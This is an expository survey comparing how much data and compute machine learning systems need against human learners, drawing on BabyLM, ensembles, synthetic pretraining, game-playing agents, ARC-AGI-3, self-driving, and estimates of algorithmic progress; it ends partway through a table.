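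Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, using a network of 3 billion parameters. The network averaged 53.57% on six sets of questions after two passes over 200 billion tokens, and 53.65% after one pass over 400 billion. Scores on individual sets differed by up to five percentage points in either direction, so the close match in the averages is partly luck.

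Four passes over the same text take four times as much compute as one pass, the same as a single pass over four times as much new text. Repetition therefore reduces the amount of new text needed but not the compute. It also limits what the scaling formula can predict, because ordinary scaling laws don't distinguish between new and repeated tokens, as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out.

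### The BabyLM contests

The BabyLM Challenge, a contest held every year since 2023, limits the text used to train a language model to 100 million words in the Strict track and 10 million in the Strict-Small track, which is about what a child hears in two years. Many of the tests use pairs of sentences such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. According to *Once Upon a Time* (2025), the 2025 round had nine tests of the model as trained and seven that followed extra training on the task.

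ELC-BERT, a variant of Google's BERT, was the first winner in both tracks. Such networks learn by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides, instead of predicting the next word. In 2024, entrants submitted 18 models to the Strict track and 32 to Strict-Small, and *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) names GPT-BERT, which combines both training methods, as the winner of both tracks. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) describes a 2025 winner on language tasks in the Strict-Small track that also filled in hidden words, and adapted its choice of which words to hide as training went on. Hiding different words on each pass turns the same sentence into a new exercise, which may be why these networks learn more from repeated text.

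On BLiMP, a large set of paired sentences that tests grammar, ELC-BERT chose the correct sentence about 85% of the time. Llama 2, which Meta trained on some 2 trillion tokens, scored about 84%, and people score about 89%. These scores alone are weak evidence for the data multiplier of more than 10,000 that they imply, because grammar is among the first things a language model learns. Yian Zhang and colleagues found in 2021 that ordinary networks of this type learn most of it from 10 to 100 million words, but need billions for common-sense knowledge. More training data therefore hardly affects the BLiMP score. Warstadt and colleagues, who organise the contest, still estimate that models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as children, and say that even then models do worse than people on many tests.

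The contests also tested whether training models more like children would help. Many entrants in the first round used a curriculum, which presents simple text first and harder text later. Most of these curricula improved the results little or not at all. Later rounds added tracks for models that also learned from pictures and for models that learned by interacting with a larger model. According to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), no entry with pictures beat the organisers' own baseline models, and no interactive entry beat the best text-only ones. So curricula, pictures and interaction don't give these networks much of an advantage. Children might still benefit from them, if their brains can use this information in ways the networks can't.

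The organisers merged those two tracks into the main ones for 2026 and added a multilingual track in English, Dutch and Chinese. A separate contest for Chinese attracted 18 teams. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports that the two best systems overall and the winners of all three tracks were BERT-type networks. The third-best system predicted the next word, so that method remains competitive.

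The first winners made hundreds of passes over their text. Since 2025 the rules have allowed only ten, though they still don't limit FLOP. Ten passes over 100 million words with a network of 100 million parameters take about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which Byrnes's gaming card could do in under three hours at full speed. The entries therefore need little compute as well as little data, but they can't do most of what people use language models for.

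### Unlimited compute

A developer with little text and plenty of compute could train much larger networks than most BabyLM entrants do. Kim, Kotha and colleagues tried this in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), using 200 million tokens of web text, or about 150 million words. Their baseline was the standard approach of enlarging the network and training on the same text repeatedly. This soon stopped working, and a network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The networks were overfitting, learning details of the training text that don't carry over to new text.

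Weight decay reduces overfitting. At each training step it shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero, so a parameter stays large only if the examples keep pushing it up. The usual setting is 0.1, but Kim and colleagues found that their two largest networks needed 3.2. With this much weight decay, the error fell steadily as the networks grew:

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

As in the scaling formula, L is the error and N is the number of parameters, here in billions. The best standard network had an error of 3.75. The 1.4-billion-parameter network with strong weight decay did as well as the standard approach would with 2.09 times as much text. An infinitely large network of this kind, with a predicted error of 3.43, would raise that figure only to 2.29 times.

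This is evidence against the idea that the brain needs little data because it is large. According to the fitted curve, a brain-sized network would have an error only about 0.04 lower than the 1.4-billion-parameter network. However, the curve is based on just four network sizes, and the largest has about 100,000 times fewer parameters than the brain has synapses. Branwen's proposal also depends on high and changing learning rates, which this experiment didn't test.

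Kim and colleagues got better results from an ensemble, a group of networks that train separately on the same text and average their predictions. Three networks of 300 million parameters each had a lower error than they had predicted a single network of any size could reach. This may be because each network learns different useful patterns, depending on its random starting point and the order in which the text is presented. The ensemble works best if each network overfits a little, so the researchers doubled the number of passes through the text and halved the weight decay. Five networks of 1.4 billion parameters each reached a data multiplier of 3.75. The often-quoted figure of 5.17 is an estimate for infinitely many networks of infinite size.

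If each member made 16 passes, as the doubling rule implies, training the five took:

5 networks × 16 passes × 2 × 10⁸ tokens × 6 × 1.4 × 10⁹ parameters = 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP

The ensemble used ten times as much compute as the single network with strong weight decay, which made eight passes over the text. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute could train a network of about a billion parameters on 21 billion tokens of new text, 100 times as much as the ensemble had. The ensemble gives the same benefit as not quite four times as much text, so using one makes sense only when text is limited.

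Most of this computation need not be repeated when people use the model. In a process called distillation, an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter networks generated text, and a single new network of that size trained on this text and the original training text. The new network kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best single network of the same size, and running it took an eighth of the compute. Distilling a single network into a new one of the same size also produced a network that did better than the first.

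The gains were similar when Kim and colleagues repeated the experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens. The error fell with more data at nearly the same rate under all three approaches, with exponents of 0.23 to 0.24. So strong weight decay and ensembles make each token as useful as a fixed number of tokens in ordinary training, but they don't make the error fall faster as data grows. If people are on an entirely different scaling curve, as Patel believes, these methods don't reproduce it.

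The same study reports a multiplier of 17.5 for mathematics. An ensemble of eight networks trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text averaged 40.6% on three tests, while one network trained on 73 billion averaged 39.2%. But all of them started from Llama 3.2, which had already learned from trillions of tokens. The network trained on 73 billion tokens also used settings from an earlier study, which the researchers improved for the 4-billion-token training before adding the ensemble. Smaller batches alone raised the average for 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%.

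### The Slowrun contest

The NanoGPT Slowrun, a public contest run by the research group Q Labs, has since taken the approach further. Participants get 100 million tokens of web text and may use almost any amount of compute to reach the lowest error on text the model hasn't seen. In March 2026, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported that an ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter networks, with 18 billion parameters in total, matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens, a data multiplier of 10.

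One pass of these ten networks over the text takes 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, 36 times as much as a compute-optimal run on a billion new tokens, and participants can make many passes. The multiplier may also be somewhat too high, because people who tune their methods for weeks against the same test text can overfit to it.

A hundred million tokens are about 75 million words, close to what a child hears by the age of twelve. The Slowrun is therefore close to a direct test of how well a network can learn from a childhood's worth of words when compute is barely limited. So far, its networks learn about as well from a hundred million tokens as an ordinary network does from a billion. Llama 3.1 trained on 15,000 times as many tokens as that ordinary network.

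### Training on text the network wrote

Another way to use spare compute is to generate more training text by paraphrasing the original. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared this with repeating the text. Paraphrasing worked better for small networks with little data, and repetition worked better for larger networks with more data. Both eventually stopped helping, even with more compute.

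Yang and colleagues went beyond paraphrase by using the connections between documents to generate new training text. Ordinary training makes little use of these connections, such as those between a novel and the screenplay based on it, because it treats each document separately. Their method finds pairs of related documents in the training text and trains a network to write the second document of a pair when given the first. This network then writes new documents based on the whole collection. From a forum post about coffee houses in San Diego, for instance, it produced an essay about espresso machines. Finally, a new network trains on the real and synthetic documents together.

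In the smaller of two experiments, the researchers had 10 billion tokens of real text and generated 75 billion tokens of synthetic text. They compared three networks with 3 billion parameters, each trained on 200 billion tokens. The network that only repeated the real text averaged 47.7% on the six sets of questions. The one that also trained on synthetic text scored 2.3 points higher, and the one that trained on 200 billion tokens of real text without repetition scored 5.5 points higher. The synthetic text gave 42% of the benefit of having 20 times as much real text. The published version, *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, adds a network with 6 billion parameters and reports up to 60% of the benefit.

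If scores rise with the logarithm of the amount of data, getting 60% of the benefit of 20 times as much data corresponds to a data multiplier of 20^0.6, or about 6. This is less than 12 (60% of 20) because each doubling of the data adds about the same number of points. The 42% in the smaller experiment corresponds to a multiplier of 3.5.

In the larger experiment, which used 50 billion real tokens and a trillion tokens of training, the synthetic documents gave 48% of the benefit. But the network used for comparison had only 482 billion unique tokens, less than ten times the 50 billion, because the researchers ran out of text. The synthetic documents gave only a sixth of the benefit when the task was predicting ordinary web text. An automated check also found factual errors in 15% of the synthetic documents in the smaller experiment and 9% in the larger one, compared with 2% of the real documents.

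Yang and colleagues matched the networks by the number of tokens in the final training run, which leaves out the compute needed to produce the synthetic text. Generating 75 billion tokens takes about an eighth as much compute as the final run. The network that generates them must also be trained first, and if that takes a full training run, the total compute more than doubles. Doubling the network's size instead would take about the same amount of compute. When the researchers did this with the repeated text, the average score rose by 2.7 points, slightly more than with the synthetic documents. The two methods helped on different tests, so using both might help more.

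### Practice without language

All the methods so far reduce the data needed by using more compute. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, found a method that reduces both data and compute. They trained their networks on sequences of moving patterns unrelated to language before training them on text.

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change state step by step, each according to its own state and those of its neighbours. Lee and colleagues generated sequences of 12 by 12 grids whose cells had ten possible states, using a tiny neural network with random parameters as the rule for each sequence. They discarded sequences that a standard compression program could shrink to less than half their size, as too repetitive to teach much. They then cut each grid into blocks of four cells, treated each block as a token, and trained a language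 model to predict the next one. Because every sequence follows a new rule, the model can't rely on remembering earlier sequences and has to work out the rule from the steps it has seen to predict the next.

After 164 million of these artificial tokens, the models trained on ordinary text. They had from 400 million to 3 billion parameters, and the largest read 98 billion tokens of text. In the main tests, their perplexity was 4% to 6% lower than that of models trained only on text. Perplexity is e^L, with L as in the scaling formula, so a 6% reduction lowers L by about 0.06. Even counting the artificial tokens, the models needed 1.3 to 1.6 times fewer tokens to match the final result of the models trained only on text. Because the networks are the same size, the compute falls by the same factor.

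Lee and colleagues also tried starting with 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary web text, ten times as much material as the automata, but the results were worse. They suggest that early in training, a language model picks up shallow patterns from text, such as which words often occur together, while the automata force it to infer a rule. Resetting the transformer's attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones, removed more of the model's advantage than resetting any other part.

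The improvement in reasoning is less clear. On a set of school mathematics problems, the share a model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 36.6% to 37.9%. On a broader set of tasks, with four attempts at each, the score rose from 25.9% to 36.5%. No one has yet shown that the benefit lasts through training runs of many trillions of tokens. When each cell had ten possible states, more training on cellular automata stopped helping beyond a certain amount.

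The experiment is still relevant to the comparison with people because a short program can generate all of this practice material. The prior that the material gives a network therefore takes up very little space, as a prior stored in a genome would have to. The experiment shows that such a prior can reduce both the data and the compute needed to learn a language, though so far by less than a factor of two.

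### How much of the gap these methods close

The compute figures in the table have different baselines, because the experiments did.

| Method | Real text used | Data multiplier | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four passes over the same text | varies | almost 4 | 4 times one pass |
| One network with strong weight decay (Kim and colleagues) | 200 million tokens | 2.09 | 8 times one pass |
| Five such networks (Kim and colleagues) | 200 million tokens | 3.75 | 80 times one pass by one network |
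| Slowrun ensemble (Q Labs) | 100 million tokens | 10 | at least 10 times one pass by one network |
| Synthetic documents (Yang and colleagues) | 10 billion tokens and more | about 3.5 to 6 | at least twice the final run, if the writing network needs a full run |
| Automata before text (Lee and colleagues) | up to 98 billion tokens | 1.3 to 1.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 times ordinary training |

The following calculation assumes that the gap between models and children is 10,000-fold, the upper end of Warstadt and colleagues' estimate, and that the multipliers can simply be multiplied together. The lower figures for the ensemble, the synthetic documents and the automata give 3.75 × 3.5 × 1.3, or about 17, which leaves a gap of nearly 600-fold. The higher figures give 10 × 6 × 1.6, or 96. Adding a factor of 4 for repetition, which generously assumes that developers now use all their text only once, raises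 the product to 384 and leaves a 26-fold gap. The largest training sets hold well over 100,000 times as many words as a child hears, so for them the remaining gap is more than ten times larger.

Nobody has shown that the gains multiply, and they probably overlap. Distillation and synthetic documents, for example, both train a network on text that another network wrote. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) describes strong weight decay, ensembles and practice on artificial data as competing ways to use compute when the text has run out. Ensembles and synthetic documents account for most of the product of the gains, and they are the methods that need extra compute. The automata are the only method in the table that reduces compute, and they contribute a factor of at most 1.6.

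## People, animals and machines learning the same tasks

Video games allow a fairer comparison between people and machines than language does, because nobody can give a person 100 million words of an unknown language and compare the result with a network's. People and machines can start the same unfamiliar game, and researchers can count the actions each needs. Researchers can also change what a learner knows in advance, by hiding familiar cues from people or building knowledge into a machine.

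### A game without familiar cues

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, and takes a key to a door. They didn't tell the players any of this, but people finished in 1.8 minutes on average. Nearly all of them went to the key before the door, because the pictures suggested what each object was for.

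The researchers then redrew the game to hide different cues while keeping the same layout and rules. Different people played each version.

| What the researchers changed | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 minutes |
| Drew objects as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| Filled empty space with textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| Swapped the pictures, so that spikes and enemies looked like treats | 6.1 minutes |
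| Filled empty space and made every platform and ladder look different | 7.6 minutes |
| Hid the objects among decoy blocks | 7.7 minutes |
| Hid all of these cues at once | 20 minutes |

In the last version, players died 40 times on average, compared with 3.3 in the original, and moved almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25.

The full game was too hard for the learning programs of the time, so Dubey and colleagues tested programs on a smaller game. Standard programs failed at that too, but one with an added reward for curiosity finished it after about 4 million actions. Hiding what objects were, where they were or which surfaces could hold the player made no significant difference to this program's performance. It took nearly twice as long when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. The researchers attribute the slowdown to the program's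 convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors everywhere on the screen and so has a prior of its own.

Hiding the cues slowed people down about elevenfold, which accounts for only part of their advantage over the program. In the smaller game, people needed about 3,000 actions and the program needed 1,300 times as many. At people's rate of about 3,000 actions a minute, 20 minutes in the hardest version would be about 60,000 actions. The program needed some 70 times that many for an easier game.

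However, the hardest version didn't remove all of people's prior knowledge. Players could still assume that things fall, that the left arrow moves a character left, and that a game has a goal. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they had great trouble finishing the game, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. The remaining factor of 70 could come from these deeper priors or from a better learning algorithm, and the experiment can't separate the two.

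Priors can also mislead people. In another game, 30 people saw a princess, assumed that she was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward, because it found prizes hidden in the empty space.

### A program that knows about objects

The opposite experiment gives a machine some of what people know. In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) did this with a program called EMPA. Its built-in assumptions are that the world contains objects of different kinds, that some of them move or pursue goals, and that things happen when two objects touch.

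EMPA describes each game as a short set of rules, such as "touching a key picks it up". It gives the most weight to the rules that best explain what has happened so far. To learn more, it plans ways to bring together kinds of objects that haven't yet touched. It then uses its best set of rules to simulate the future and search for a way to win.

The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games. They measured efficiency by the share of levels a player completed and the number completed per action. EMPA was within a factor of ten of people on 79 games, and did better than people on about two thirds of them. Double DQN, a standard deep-learning program, was over 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and over 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In a game about pushing boxes into holes, EMPA and the median person completed all five levels in under 1,000 actions. Double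 DQN took 250,000 actions to complete two levels and never completed the other three.

This is the lamp puzzle on a larger scale. Even with only ten kinds of object, EMPA's language can describe more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ games, but the answers to 125 well-chosen yes-or-no questions would be enough to single out one of them (2¹²⁵ ≈ 4 × 10³⁷). A learner that chooses informative actions can easily get that much information from a few hundred of them.

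Tsividis and colleagues also gave EMPA two advantages over a person. It receives a list of the objects and their positions, whereas people have to find the objects in a picture. The games are also written in the same language as EMPA's candidate rules, so the correct rules are always among the candidates. The experiment shows that suitable priors and ordinary search can be enough to learn a simple game as fast as people do. People get their priors from some combination of a small genome and a long childhood, but the experiment doesn't show how a machine could get such priors for the real world, where nobody can supply the list of objects.

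### Practice inside a learned model

Most game-playing programs don't start with anything like the ideas built into EMPA, and many have needed enormous amounts of practice. Knoche calculates that AlphaStar learned from 18 years' worth of human StarCraft games and then from another 13,300 years' worth of games against itself. According to *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021), some record-setting programs for the Atari games of the 1970s and 1980s trained on 100 billion frames, or 52.7 years of continuous play.

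These programs are model-free, meaning they adjust their behaviour directly from the results of their actions. Model-based programs also practise on their own predictions. EfficientZero, a model-based program, was the first to beat the average human score on a set of 26 Atari games after only two hours of play. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) compares it with DQN, an earlier model-free program that needed 500 times as much play for similar results.

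*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an improved version. One part of its network condenses the screen into a short description. A second part uses this description and a possible action to predict the next description and any reward. Other parts identify promising actions and estimate how many points will follow from a given situation.

Before each move in an Atari game, the program picks up to eight candidate actions and looks ahead by simulating 16 moves in total. It spends most of these on the candidates that look best, then chooses the action with the best result. Afterwards, it trains the part that suggests actions to match the search result, so that part gradually learns to suggest good moves first. The program also records its play and reanalyses old moments with its newer, better model. This allows it to find better alternatives to poor early moves without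 playing those moments again.

EfficientZero V2 averaged 2.43 after two hours of play, with a median of 1.29, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a person scores 1. It beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games. The average somewhat overstates its performance across the games, because *Breakout*, *Demon Attack* and *Asterix* contribute more than half of the total. In the detective game *Private Eye*, the program scored about 100 points, while people scored nearly 70,000. It scored nothing in *Freeway*, where a chicken must cross a busy road to earn a point. People can guess that the goal is to cross the road, but planning helps the program little until it has found a reward to plan for.

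The training took little compute. Wang and colleagues report that a simulated walking robot took 2.7 hours to train for 100,000 steps on a server with eight RTX 3090 gaming cards. If all eight ran at full speed in ordinary precision, the training used about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is what a brain does in 50 minutes at the central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Atari games probably need more because the program has to process images. In both cases, the program learns only one task and has to start again for the next.

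### Diamonds from recorded play

*Minecraft* is much closer to an open world. To find a diamond, a player has to gather wood, craft a series of better tools and dig deep underground, which takes an experienced person about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes DreamerV3, the first program to do it from scratch, without human examples. DreamerV3 practised in the game itself for up to 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours. It had some help, including a simplified way of crafting tools.

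Its successor, Dreamer 4, did not play the game during training. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing, along with their mouse and keyboard actions. It first learned to predict how the picture would change after each action. It then learned to imitate the players and to recognise when they had achieved something, such as making a pickaxe. Finally, it practised within its own predictions of the game and adjusted its behaviour according to whether each attempt went better or worse than expected.

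The researchers then let it play 1,000 hour-long games in new worlds, prompting it with a fixed series of intermediate tasks. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of the games, made an iron one in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. An earlier program from OpenAI had learned by imitation from 270,000 hours of online video, a hundred times as much, and rarely got further than making sticks.

Dreamer 4 predicts *Minecraft* well enough for a person to play inside its simulation. A human player completed 14 of 16 tasks there, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. But each prediction is based on only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes turn into other items.

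The model gained most of this knowledge from watching. When Hafner and colleagues removed the record of players' actions from all but 100 hours of the video, the model still predicted the effects of actions nearly as well by their two measures. A child could similarly learn a lot about how the world works by watching, and need only a little practice to connect that knowledge to their own movements.

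Dreamer 4's network has 2 billion parameters and trained on 256 to 1,024 of Google's TPU v5p chips, each of which can perform about 4.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. When the researchers compared different designs, they trained each model for 48 hours. At full speed, a run of that length takes 2 × 10²² FLOP on 256 chips and 8 × 10²² on 1,024. A brain at the central rate would perform 9 × 10²¹ FLOP in 2,541 hours. So Dreamer 4 may have used several times more compute than a person who played for 2,541 hours, and the person would be far better at the game by the end.

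### Whether imagined practice counts

Byrnes objects to the claim that such programs are as sample-efficient as people. His example is AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing about 40 million games against itself. If someone showed that it needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could have simulated the rest internally, Byrnes would find that interesting, but he says "I still care about the 40,000,000 number".

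EfficientZero V2's settings show how much difference this makes. The program makes about one update for every real decision, and each update uses 256 moments from its record. If it searches each of these again with 16 imagined moves, it imagines about 4,000 moves for every one it plays:

256 moments × 16 imagined moves = 4,096 imagined moves per real move

Two hours of play come with more than 8,000 hours of imagined play at the speed of the real game, or 11 months without a break.

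People also imagine things, and a resting rat's hippocampus replays recent routes at up to about 20 times the original speed. But even a whole day of replay at that speed would provide less than 500 hours of practice. Byrnes also points out that people replaying a memory mostly aren't paying attention to anything else, so the replay takes the place of new experience instead of adding to it. A commenter on Knoche's essay suggested that people might unconsciously run much faster simulations, but Byrnes doesn't find that plausible.

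Whether to count imagined practice depends on the purpose. For a robot that breaks when it falls, only real falls matter, so two hours of real practice should be counted as two hours, however much imagined practice goes with it. But this kind of model-based learning can explain how people learn so quickly only if the brain does a comparable amount of hidden practice. EMPA is a better candidate in this respect, because its advantage comes mostly from prior knowledge of what to look for.

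Imagined practice also takes computation. Knoche expects that a general system built on these methods would need little real experience but far more computation for each piece of it. That would support the idea that human-like learning is possible with existing methods but needs a lot of computation.

Developers of language models have mostly done without a model of the world for them to practise in. After training the models on text, they train them on problems a computer can check, in areas such as mathematics and programming. There, running a program usually takes fewer resources and is more accurate than predicting what it would do. This is not true of trying out a business decision or a medical treatment, and Knoche says nobody has yet built a model of the world general enough for practising these.

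### Chicks, infants and neurons in a dish

In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Branwen argues that networks seem to learn about as efficiently as people and animals whenever the comparison is narrow and fair, so it is strange that they need so much data overall. Some of his examples come from studies that gave networks nearly the same visual input as animals or infants.

*Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey et al., 2023) compares neural networks with newborn chicks, whose visual experience researchers can control completely. Pandey and colleagues raised chicks in chambers where the only object was a single shape on a screen. They then built a virtual copy of the chamber, recorded what a simulated chick would see as it moved around, and trained networks on these images. Like the chicks, the networks learned to recognise the object from new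 angles. So for this task, a general-purpose network needed no more visual experience than an animal. However, the task is simple, and recognising an object is only a small part of what a chick can do with its eyes.

Vong and colleagues (2024) did something similar with language in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*. A child in Australia wore a head camera now and then between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The researchers trained a network on 61 hours of this video, about 1% of the child's waking time, together with a transcript of what people said. They gave the network a word such as "ball" and four pictures to choose from. It chose correctly about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A network trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet did only slightly better.

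This shows that a network with no built-in knowledge of language needs very little experience to begin connecting words with things. But a two-year-old can also form sentences and ask for the ball, and the network could do neither. As with the grammar tests for small language models, the first steps seem to need little data, and the gap between children and networks appears later.

In *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, Khajehnejad and colleagues (2025) connected cultures of living neurons, grown on a chip, to a simplified version of *Pong*. Electrical signals conveyed the ball's position to the neurons, and the neurons' activity moved the paddle. With the same limited amount of play, the cultures did better than three standard reinforcement learning programs.

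The comparison set a low bar because all three programs were model-free, and Tsividis and colleagues point out that such programs are still moving at random after the few hundred actions in which people learn a game. The cultures didn't play well either. A fairer comparison would use a program designed to learn from little play, such as EfficientZero. The result suggests that living neurons adapt quickly even without the structure of a brain, but it does little to explain why people learn so much from a lifetime of experience.

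### Learning without changing any parameters

A trained language model can also learn quickly. If its input includes one example of an unfamiliar notation, it can often use that notation correctly in its answer. This is called in-context learning. The model's parameters don't change, and what it has learned exists only in the signals passing through the network while the example is in its input.

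*A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), by Tanzer and colleagues, compares how well a person and several language models learn to translate Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. They all worked from the same grammar book, word list and examples. The person did better than the best model of 2023, but not by a wide margin. In 2024, Google reported that its Gemini 1.5 Pro did about as well as the person.

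Games provide a harder test, because the learner has to find out the rules by acting. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit organisation that designs tests for AI, released *ARC-AGI-3*, a set of small games that people can solve. The games have no instructions, so a system has to work out what its actions do and what the goal is. Under the rule published at the launch, the score for each level is the human number of actions divided by the system's, squared. A system that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets a quarter of the credit for that level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%.

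The best model at the launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The foundation measured 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. These figures are for the foundation's standard harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes on its actions. Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, which used OpenAI's own methods for managing what the model keeps in its input. A model with the same parameters can therefore learn much better or worse depending on how well the software helps it remember what it has tried.

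In March, it was still reasonable to say that language models couldn't learn a new game efficiently. By September, one model could learn one in about as few actions as people need, at least with its developer's harness. But the score counts only the actions in the new game, not the trillions of tokens the model had trained on, any practice on similar games, or its reasoning between actions. That reasoning is another form of imagined practice, so Byrnes's objection applies here too.

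EMPA's designers wrote its priors by hand. A language model gets priors that serve the same purpose from its training, and can then learn some new tasks about as fast as people do. Fast learning from a few examples therefore no longer clearly separates people from machines. They differ in how much experience they need to become fast learners, and no result on ARC-AGI-3 can reduce that difference. A model also loses what it learns in context unless it keeps notes or trains on them, whereas a person who has learned a game can play it again next month.

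### The learner driver

Learning to drive, the most popular example of human sample efficiency, raises all these issues. A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours. At an average of 30 miles an hour, 30 hours of lessons cover 900 miles. By Knoche's figures, Waymo's driverless cars have covered about 200 million miles, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with the company's supervised system, or about 11 million times as far as the learner.

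Self-driving cars have to be safer than newly qualified drivers. Teenagers who have just passed their test crash much more often than experienced drivers, and a company whose cars crashed at that rate would not stay in business for long. Many of the extra miles the cars drive go towards rare events, which a learner may not meet in 30 hours either. Companies may not have trained on all the recorded miles, since most are uneventful.

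The experiment with the redrawn game supports Knoche's reply that the teenager has already had nearly two decades of other training. A learner driver who had never seen a road, a pedestrian or a moving object would be like the players who couldn't tell a ladder from empty space.

Byrnes accepts that comparing the lessons alone is unfair, so his test also gives the machine a childhood's worth of experience. He expects every known algorithm to fail even then, so he thinks the example still shows that something is missing.

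Self-driving companies already train their systems in learned models, so the general idea of practising in one can't explain the difference. Waymo trains its system on billions of simulated miles, some of them in a simulator based on Google's Genie 3, a model that generates interactive video. Tesla has built a similar simulator from recordings from its customers' cars.

The simulators can run in a data centre, but the network that steers has to fit into the 16 gigabytes of memory in Tesla's onboard computer, and Knoche blames this limit for much of the problem. At 4 bits for each of 1.5 × 10¹⁴ synapses, a brain-sized network would take up 75,000 gigabytes, nearly 5,000 times as much. He gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, if it had over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's computer.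 That is much more driving than a learner gets, though a teenager has far more than two years of experience in total.

Byrnes doesn't accept that memory is the obstacle, and it needn't be one in his test, because a network too large to fit in a car could still drive a simulated car from a data centre, or a real one on a closed track by radio. Limited memory is a good reason why companies can't sell such a system, but it doesn't explain why nobody has demonstrated a large network that learns to drive in 30 hours.

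## Gains in training efficiency and the case for a much cheaper algorithm

Byrnes may be right that today's learning algorithms lack something, but developers have made them much more compute-efficient without it. Every year, they can match an older model's results with a fraction of the compute it took. If this continues long enough, training might need only as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, without any great discovery. Whether that is plausible depends on what exactly is becoming more efficient, and published estimates differ on both this and the rate of improvement.

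### How fast the cost falls

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, compared 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023 by their error on standard collections of text. Newer models were usually larger too, so the researchers had to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of size. They started from Hoffmann's scaling formula and replaced the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D with "effective" values that grow with the year of publication, Y:

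N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the rates at which methods get better at using parameters and data. A newer model performs like an older one with more parameters and more text. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so efficiency in using compute improves at the rate a + b. In the researchers' preferred fit, the compute needed for a given error halves every 8.4 months, or falls roughly threefold a year. The 95% interval for the halving time is about 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold fall each year.

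Error in predicting text is a narrow measure of ability, and the best models score near the maximum on most broader tests within a few years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, address this by putting many tests on one scale. They use the scores of models that have taken both an old test and a new one to work out how much harder the new one is, which lets them compare models that never took the same test. On this scale, the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about 6 times a year, with a range of 1 to 50. The low end would mean that methods don't improve at all, so the range is wide enough to be compatible with the earlier result. Part of the difference between the two estimates may come from what developers do after the main training run, such as fine-tuning on good answers. This can raise test scores a lot, and the 2024 study leaves it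 out.

The highest estimates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls once some model has reached it. Its headline estimate is a factor of 60 per year, but the median of the fitted trends is 16. The author expected a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

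Catch-up looks so fast partly because the first model to reach a level often uses more compute than necessary. A reader of the LessWrong version of the analysis replied that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drive most of the result, and that their developers are widely believed to have used a great deal of compute to make up for poor methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* compares the final training run of Llama 3.1-405B, which took 30.84 million GPU hours, with that of DeepSeek-V3, which came out five months later and took 2.788 million on less powerful chips. If that elevenfold fall continued at the same rate, it would be about 300-fold in a year, but much of it may only reflect Llama's unusually high compute use.

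The training data of newer models may also include more of the test questions. Many of these models reason at length before they answer, which moves some of the compute from training to use.

| Estimate | What it holds fixed | Fall per year | Time for a 500-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | error in predicting text | about 3 times | 5.7 years |
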